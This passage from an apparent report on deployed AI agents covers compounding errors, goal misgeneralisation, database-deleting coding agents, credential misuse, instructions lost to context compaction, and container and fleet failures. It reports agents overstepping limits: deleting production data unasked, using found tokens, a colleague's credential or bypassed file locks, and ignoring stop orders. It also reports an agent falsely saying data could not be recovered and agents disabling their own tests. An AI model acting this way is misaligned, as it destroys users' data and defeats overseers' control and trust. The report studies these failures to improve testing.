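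*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% risk. After 30 minutes, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs has dropped from 5.5% to about 1.5% per minute. The curve would make agents appear to become more reliable, even though the risk on each task never changed.

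Repeating each task helps separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within every task, and tasks of different lengths are otherwise equally hard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. Zhao tested this on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and found no evidence of falling risk for any model. For five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk. In the later release, that finding depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for the leading models when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. Even a real rise could mean either that errors compound or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person.

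Reading individual runs shows more directly how errors spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It made no new kind of mistake in those turns, but it never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

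Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the study includes only failures, it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared methods of choosing actions in fully predictable environments and found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error. Agents that looked ahead at the consequences of each option did recover, wherever the first error occurred. How much errors compound therefore depends partly on the agent's design.

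Independent errors also fail to explain some sharp drops in success over just a few steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a robot agent that reliably moves a coloured cube but fails completely at a task of three sequential steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of success, the agent would complete 86% of such tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes most runs as either going well or failing badly, for reasons that researchers can't yet reliably predict. If so, a moderate average score may combine many good runs with a few disastrous ones.

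### The reality gap in robotics

Robot builders dealt with environment shift long before language-model agents existed. Training in a simulator is cheap and doesn't break hardware, but simulated friction, motors and camera images only approximate real ones. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

One response is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator so widely that the real world may look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 centimetres, even with distracting objects in view or part of the target hidden, and the researchers used it to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene. They knew of no earlier deep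 network that had transferred to the real world after training only on simulated colour images. However, the task was a mild test of the gap between simulation and reality. The network located objects in single images, so an error on one image did not affect the next, whereas a slipping grip changes everything a robot hand has to do next.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reports that engineers still model the system carefully for harder tasks, such as turning an object in a robot hand. They first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it against measurements, then randomise around that starting point so that the simulated range covers the real one. Many of the resulting policies have memory, which lets a robot adjust to its surroundings during a run.

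The gap was still an open research problem in 2025, when *The Reality Gap in Robotics* surveyed its causes, remedies and ways to measure it. The survey presents the remedies as ways to reduce the gap, and regards good simulation as a cost-effective basis for future robots. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), sharper mathematics won't remove the simulation lemma's dependence on the length of a run. The paper proposes training simulators with a minimax objective, which minimises the worst case instead of the average.

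Randomisation only covers what someone thought to vary. A simulator that varies friction widely prepares a robot for a slippery floor but not for a loose cable.

### The right skill for the wrong goal

A change in environment can reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, even if it remains skilled. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

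Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent acts capably in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. An agent whose capabilities failed would instead die or get stuck. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but during training an agent that always moved right earned as much as one that looked for the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. This is another case of underspecification, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

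A score that looks like partial success can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to check how many coins an agent would collect in passing, collected it in 55.50%. The standard agent would move past a coin without turning back for it, and its higher score could plausibly come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

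An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the training goal instead of the goal itself. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key helped. When the ratio was reversed, the agents often went on collecting keys they had no use for before opening the remaining chests.

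Variety in training helps if it includes situations where the intended goal and the easier substitute call for different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But in the 2023 replication, training on 100,000 different levels did not help when the coin was at the end of every one. In a maze game where the target always lay near one corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the target was quite large. These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on games, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how common it is among language-model agents.

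### When deployment changes the world

Deploying an agent can also change its environment, which we have so far treated as different from the test environment but fixed. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and therefore the traffic itself.

The effect can make a bad prediction look correct. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model predicts will default. The higher payments make them more likely to default, so the records seem to confirm the model. If the model had predicted less risk, the lender would have offered some of the same people cheaper loans, and they might have repaid them.

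People may also respond to a model deliberately. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a family buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The survey writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears after a model with parameters θ is deployed. When the distribution shifts, the usual response is to retrain on the new cases, but releasing the retrained model can shift it again. *Performative Prediction* describes a more useful target, an equilibrium in which the model is the best one for the distribution it produces.

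The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example fails to refer 10% of fraudulent claims to a person and pays them instead. If one claim in a thousand is fraudulent, it pays one fraudulent claim for every 10,000 it handles. If people learn that the agent is easy to fool, fraud might rise to one claim in a hundred. The agent would then pay ten fraudulent claims for every 10,000, even though its error rate on each kind of claim would be the same as in the test.

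This limits how much reweighting can correct, because the mix of situations in deployment now depends on which agent the company releases. Recent records from the live service reflect how people behaved towards the previous agent, so they leave out the claims people will invent once they discover the new agent's weaknesses.

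## Real credentials and actions that cannot be undone

Developers train coding agents to finish tasks, often by rewarding them when their code passes its tests. An agent trained this way tends to try another approach when the first one fails. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such training makes agents keep trying long after their attempts stop achieving anything. This mostly wastes time in a sandbox, but an agent with real credentials can destroy data as it keeps trying.

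Suppose the login-repair agent wants to empty a practice database before running its tests, and the database rejects its password. Without stopping to ask, the agent searches nearby files for another password and empties the first database that accepts it. In the sandbox, this harms nobody, because the testers wrote all the files and the only password the agent can find opens another practice database.

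In the live system, the agent can take the same steps as in the test, and the two transcripts could be almost identical until the agent deletes the customers' records. It can delete them because an engineer has left a key in one of the files, and that key also opens the customer database. The database checks whether the key is valid but not why the agent is using it, so the command goes through. The outcome depends on what the key gives access to and whether anyone can restore the data, and an ordinary sandbox tests neither.

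### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

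The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. For this it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets programs send commands to an online service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave control over everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one deletion request, which Railway carried out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, the volume's own backups.

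Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms most of this but disagrees about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and the setup process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. He adds that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

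Crane wrote in the first post that, thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether the data was recoverable, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. The post also described customers arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane had spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

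Railway recovered the data, according to a later post by Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when they got in touch. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Neither company mentioned a permanent loss in its later statements, so the known harm is a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers.

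According to Crane, Cooper's first reply included the words "We have evals for this." Railway tests its own assistant against real-world cases and holds the assistant's destructive changes for the user to review. But PocketOS was using another company's agent, which sent its command straight to the API.

A test for this failure would need a staging environment with a wrong password, a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a simulated hosting service that deletes the production volume and its backups on the first request. The grader should fail any agent that uses the token for anything other than managing domains, even if the request does no damage.

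### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into building an app there when the agent deleted the live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes, and by SaaStr's count had warned it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. The SaaStr team also hadn't realised that the preview version of the app shared a database with the live one. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted the live records.

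Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the exact figures, 1,206 and "1,196+", appeared in the agent's own message. SaaStr repeats them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that NDTV reproduces that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

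The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes. SaaStr attributes the agent's mistake to its lack of access to that documentation. The deletion was reversible, but a user who trusted the agent might have given up on recovering the data. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

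Masad promised to separate the development and production databases, and Replit's *Data recovery* now gives a different recovery method for each. A test could easily have reproduced the old arrangement. The tester would connect the preview app to a database of simulated customers, declare a freeze, and make a query return nothing. A grader would compare the database before and after, ask the agent whether the data was recoverable, and check the answer against what the rollback function could restore.

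### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The engineer Alexey Grigorev also lost a production database, but his agent used access he had given it and announced the destructive command before running it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Grigorev put the site on the same cloud setup as the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Claude had advised keeping the two sites separate, but sharing the setup saved $5 to $10 a month.

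Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped the process and told Claude to delete only the duplicates, then copied over the old state file so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one.

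Claude had been removing the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool. When that stopped working, it said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command instead because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. Because Terraform was now using the old state file, the command removed the course platform, including the database's automatic snapshots and the database itself, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. With the state file in use earlier, it would probably have removed only the duplicates. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

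Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev accepted the blame for relying too much on the agent and on untested backups, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

In a sandbox that contains only the duplicates, the command that destroyed the platform would pass. To expose the problem, testers would have to put an older service with data in the same account and supply its state file partway through the cleanup. They could also script a user who approves whatever sounds reasonable, as Grigorev did. The grader would check that the older service and its backups had survived.

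### What the agents' confessions are worth

Crane said that the PocketOS agent had "confessed in writing". When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked.

Both agents gave these explanations afterward, when asked. A language model can use the conversation so far to write a plausible account of a mistake, whether or not that account matches what led to the action. Some questions also contain much of the answer. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, but it also wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible, so there is no special reason to trust its account of its own panic.

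A confession can still include facts that people can check. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands, and Crane confirmed that the rule matched Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules. But the rule was about git, a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent had deleted a volume through a hosting service, so it broke the rule only if the rule is read broadly. What an agent writes before it acts, such as Claude's remark that the destroy command would be simpler, is a better guide than a confession, although it may also be incomplete.

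### The access-management objection

Many engineers regard these cases as ordinary failures of access management, the control of who can do what in a computer system. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticised both Railway's all-powerful tokens and PocketOS's decision to store one with its code. Madden (2026) wrote in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the blog of the database-tool company Prisma, that such disasters "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures."

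People make the same mistakes as agents. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The objection is also right about prevention. A token limited to domain operations would have protected the PocketOS database whatever the agent did, and a separate production database would have protected the data in the Replit case.

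But the weak access controls would have done no harm that day if the PocketOS agent had reported the credential mismatch and waited. Instead, it went looking for a token. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, whereas the forum customer meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one. Testers can measure an agent's search for another route separately by holding the access controls fixed.

Access controls also can't block everything an agent shouldn't do, because agents need much of their owners' authority to be useful. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the production credentials. The agent needs permission to delete files, and the same permission lets it delete the credentials. Three of the four agents tested on this example deleted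 them.

Refusing permission may not stop an agent. In the interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one person described refusing several requests from an agent, which then continued with a different approach. The person had wanted to rule out the whole idea, but the refusals had blocked only particular actions. The study suggests designing permission systems to give stronger warnings or require extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

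In this case, the developer had also seen the tendency before release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated computers, but judged that it did not affect the decision to release. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk, which mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". In one case, according to The American Bazaar, the model used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that was not its own. The internal pilot had the stray credentials that sandboxes usually lack, and it exposed the behaviour about two months before the PocketOS deletion, so the deletion was partly a case of a known problem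 reaching a customer.

### How often agents look for another way

An agent with full permissions in a sandbox has little reason to look for workarounds. *Permission Denied* (2026) compared coding agents in a sandbox designed to block nothing with agents under strict security rules derived from US government standards. Under the strict rules, 675 of 2,051 runs hit at least one refusal. Runs that hit a block on network access averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a block on special privileges. Some of the repeated refusals may come from software retrying automatically rather than from an agent looking for a way around the block.

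Lim and Neo (2026) tested something close to the PocketOS situation in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through, then continued each one with a language model playing the user and writing the tools' replies. In one scenario, the agent had to submit a code change, its own credential failed, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs.

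These rates probably understate the tendency, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential. They are also low enough for a small test to miss. If an agent does this in 1% of runs, a test of 20 runs has an 82% chance of finding nothing. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the change from the colleague's account. When the user objected to this and asked whether the agent could withdraw the change, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

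The models worked around locked files far more often. When the file they had to edit was read-only, they bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. Many users would be glad of this, since a read-only file may just have the wrong settings. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the runs with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 did so in 13 of 100 runs. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then wrote that it needed to work around it.

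Tests that state clearly what an agent may touch can also be misleading. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether they included such a statement. The agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so a test that does will make an agent look more careful than it is in ordinary use. The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three products that were more permissive.

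*SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. In one data-migration task, all four agent-model pairings shown in the study copied production credentials into files. The study generated scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so its rate is not a good estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work.

Giving agents an easy way to ask for help reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues placed obstacles in software-repair tasks and recorded 19,371 runs by eight models. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, but about a third still continued until they ran out of steps. Some guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to recognise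 that it needed outside help.

When agents had a tool for handing a problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs with an unsafe request after the problem arose fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. A few agents also handed over tasks too early, when a retry would have worked.

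## Long runs, large data and faults in the surroundings

A language model works only from the text in its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). For an agent, that text includes the user's instructions, the agent's own reasoning and the results of its tool calls. Short test tasks fit easily, but a real mailbox or a two-day programming job may not. When the window is nearly full, the harness has to make room. It usually does this by compaction, which replaces the original text with a model's summary of the work so far. The agent then continues from the summary.

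An instruction survives compaction only if the summary includes it, and summaries can be very short. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that several open models reduced 100,000 tokens of history to between about 350 and 860 tokens. The models' summaries of 10,000-token histories were about as long, so in a long run ten times as much material has to fit in the same space. A larger context window delays compaction, but models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains everything they need, according to *Slipstream* (2026), a study of how to check such summaries.

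### From a trial inbox to a real one

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, described how an AI agent started deleting mail from her real inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on a Mac mini. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows Yue telling the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 PM while it kept issuing commands to clear out everything old. She ended up running to the computer.

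Accounts differ on how much mail Yue lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, saying the real inbox was so large that it triggered a summary, which lost the instruction. This would explain why the trial inbox didn't reveal the problem. An inbox that fits in the context window never triggers compaction, so more weeks of trials would have gone just as well. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. Asked on X whether this was a deliberate test, Yue called it a rookie mistake and added that "real inboxes hit different," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

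Wang and colleagues recreated the case. Their agent, which ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had a mailbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens. A scripted user asked for suggestions, told the agent not to act until told to, and after that only urged it to continue. The harness summarized the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers took 20 runs as far as the summary, then continued each one five times with a different prompt, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 sessions.

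The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 25 sessions the summary had kept the instruction, and the agent deleted mail in only 2 of them (8%). In the other 75, it did so in 28 (37%). The sessions share 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. For a cleaner comparison, another 100 sessions continued from the same summaries and mailboxes, but the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent deleted mail in 13 of these. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for much of the harm, but not all. In one failure, the agent wrote something like an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

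In a broader test, the same researchers inserted standing instructions, such as a request for metric units, into long histories. The summaries kept 17% of these instructions on average. With one summariser on records of tool use, 36% of instructions in the user's first message survived, compared with 80% of those in the last. This matters because people tend to state their ground rules at the start. Many of the histories consisted of separate conversations joined end to end, which might make an early instruction look irrelevant. But even when the constraints came from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping a separate list of standing instructions worked much better. A small model compiled the list by reading each user message, and the harness added it after every summary. The list captured more than 90% of the instructions.

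### Why long benchmarks can miss the loss

A test can be long enough to trigger compaction and still not expose this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks lasting hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and varied how early compaction began. Starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did clearly worse with early compaction, and only on one of the three benchmarks.

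The summaries also lost rules as runs went on. ProgramBench, the program-building benchmark, forbids agents to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit a wrapper around the original. On average, the first summary in a run left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that is dropped stays out. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

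The scores held up because an agent can reread its files to see what it has built and what remains to be done. The rules existed only in the conversation, so compaction could remove them. Salle and colleagues also saw cheating in these runs, but it began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not set it off. This experiment shows that rules disappear, but the inbox experiment is better evidence that agents then break them.

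Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, containing 269 instructions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction not to act without approval resembles those left out most often. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of the instructions, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and histories, and more than a third of the real instructions described features of the product, which a summary has to include anyway for the work to continue.

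A test for this failure therefore has to state a rule only in the conversation, continue past compaction, and check whether the agent still follows the rule.

### Restarts, replacements and shutdowns

An agent can also lose its place because the program running it stops. Companies often run agents in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Platforms such as Docker treat containers as disposable and routinely stop, restart and replace them, for example to install an update. But frameworks for building agents let an agent resume yesterday's conversation or wait indefinitely for a person to approve its next action, both of which depend on the agent keeping its place.

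Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied what happens when these assumptions meet. They compared the documentation of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, with that of three container platforms and derived 14 guarantees that a deployment has to provide. They then checked the code and deployment files of 433 public agent systems. Each guarantee applies only to some systems, and the files don't always settle whether a system provides it, so the totals vary:

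| Problem | Systems assessed | Systems with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A restart erases saved conversations, paused runs or memories | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Replacing the container erases them | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| A restart erases a run that is waiting for a person | 56 | 23 (41.1%) |
| The code has no way to resume interrupted background work | 61 | 54 (88.5%) |
| A shutdown allows less time than running work may need | 8 | 8 (100%) |
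| A sudden kill leaves outside resources running, some of them billable | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |

The shutdown problem comes from two default settings. LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker kills the container after 10.

To test whether these problems cause real failures, the researchers restarted, replaced, stopped or killed 12 of the systems while they were in use. Of the 16 failures they had predicted from the files, 14 occurred. In the other two cases, both in the same system, the ready-made software had safeguards that the files did not show. The researchers picked the 12 systems to cover as many guarantees as possible, so 14 out of 16 measures how accurate the predictions were, not how often agents fail. The larger survey covers only public Python projects that use LangGraph, and companies' private systems may be better or worse.

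Resuming interrupted work can do more harm than losing it. When LangGraph's server resumes an interrupted run, it repeats the step that was in progress. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example pays a customer $40, and the container stops before the harness records the payment. After the restart, the agent may pay the $40 again. The model has made no mistake, because nothing in its context shows that the first payment went through. Five of the 122 repairs that Mastouri and colleagues found in developers' records guard against this by ensuring that repeating an action has no further effect.

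An ordinary sandbox trial won't reveal these failures. It starts from a clean copy, so the agent has no history to lose, and it normally ends before anything restarts.

### A puzzle with unreliable surroundings

Deployed agents can meet several kinds of trouble at once. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) studies this with a small game in which an agent moves around a square grid and must collect three keys before leaving through a door. The agent sees only the five-by-five area around it.

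The game adds four kinds of difficulty. Some tiles follow hidden rules. For example, a tile may turn into a key if the agent has plenty of energy, but into a hazard if it has little. Each tile in the agent's view has up to a 20% chance of being shown wrongly, and up to 10% of the agent's moves fail at random. The surroundings also change as hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent somewhere else every 50 steps. Finally, the agent's abilities change every 100 steps, so moving may become less reliable or looking around may use more resources.

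Each of five models played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report a clear gap between solving a task and coping with realistic conditions. No model won more than half its games at any grid size, but the main results can't measure the gap because they include no games without the disturbances. Some of the decline on larger grids may be due to the longer distance to the door. The changes in ranking are also weak evidence, since on the largest grid GPT-5 mini won 15 games and GPT-5.2 won 13.

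The researchers also tested some disturbances separately. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the grid this way. But each setting had only five games, so a single win changes the rate by 20 percentage points. The experiment provides even less evidence about changes in the agent's own abilities, because the first such change came at step 100. The four stronger models' winning games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before then.

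The puzzle tests whether a model can adapt when its information is poor, which a deployed agent often has to do. It is a much weaker test of harmful behaviour. The prompt warns the agent that its observations may be wrong and that the world may change, a warning deployed agents seldom get. The prompt also repeats the goal at every step, so the agent can't lose its instructions as Yue's did. And the agent has no way to stop and ask for help, as the agent at PocketOS should have done when it met the credential mismatch.

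### A power cut that stalled a fleet

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

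According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

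The city's account is more serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and two other incidents in which cars obstructed firefighters. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes that busy staff left many others unrecorded, but concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing.

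Asking a remote worker for confirmation is sensible for a single car, which gets a quick answer and passes its test if a worker is free. In a widespread power cut, many cars need the same workers at the same time. Suppose ten workers can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Testing one car at a thousand dark signals would not reveal this delay, because it depends on how many other cars are asking for help at the same time.

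Stalled cars can also block one another, as Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that evening (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Workers might have to free certain cars before others can move, which would be difficult if the system treats each car separately.

The weakness had not shown up even on public roads, where the confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts. Waymo had introduced the requests early in its deployment, when it wanted to be especially careful. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account that the cars waited as designed. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power.

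### Which tests would have caught these failures

A full mailbox, a restart and a power cut are ordinary events, and over enough steps an operator should expect even the less common ones. They became harmful because of how the agents responded. One agent deleted mail it had been told to leave alone, and a taxi stayed stopped in front of an ambulance.

A longer test would probably have caught the inbox failure. Wang and colleagues needed only 460 emails. If an agent fails in 30% of runs, ten independent runs have about a 3% chance of missing the problem. A longer test alone would not catch the restart failures, since an agent could work for a week without interruption and pass. One restart midway through a short trial would expose many of them. Developers can also check nine of the 14 guarantees from the code and deployment files without running the agent.

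Waymo could have tested a single car for years without seeing the backlog. To find it, Waymo needed to simulate hundreds of cars reaching dark traffic lights at the same time, or calculate how many requests its remote workers could answer. Adding random noise, as in the grid puzzle, would probably not have exposed any of these failures, because none of them began with an agent misreading its surroundings or failing to carry out a move.

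## Strangers and other agents

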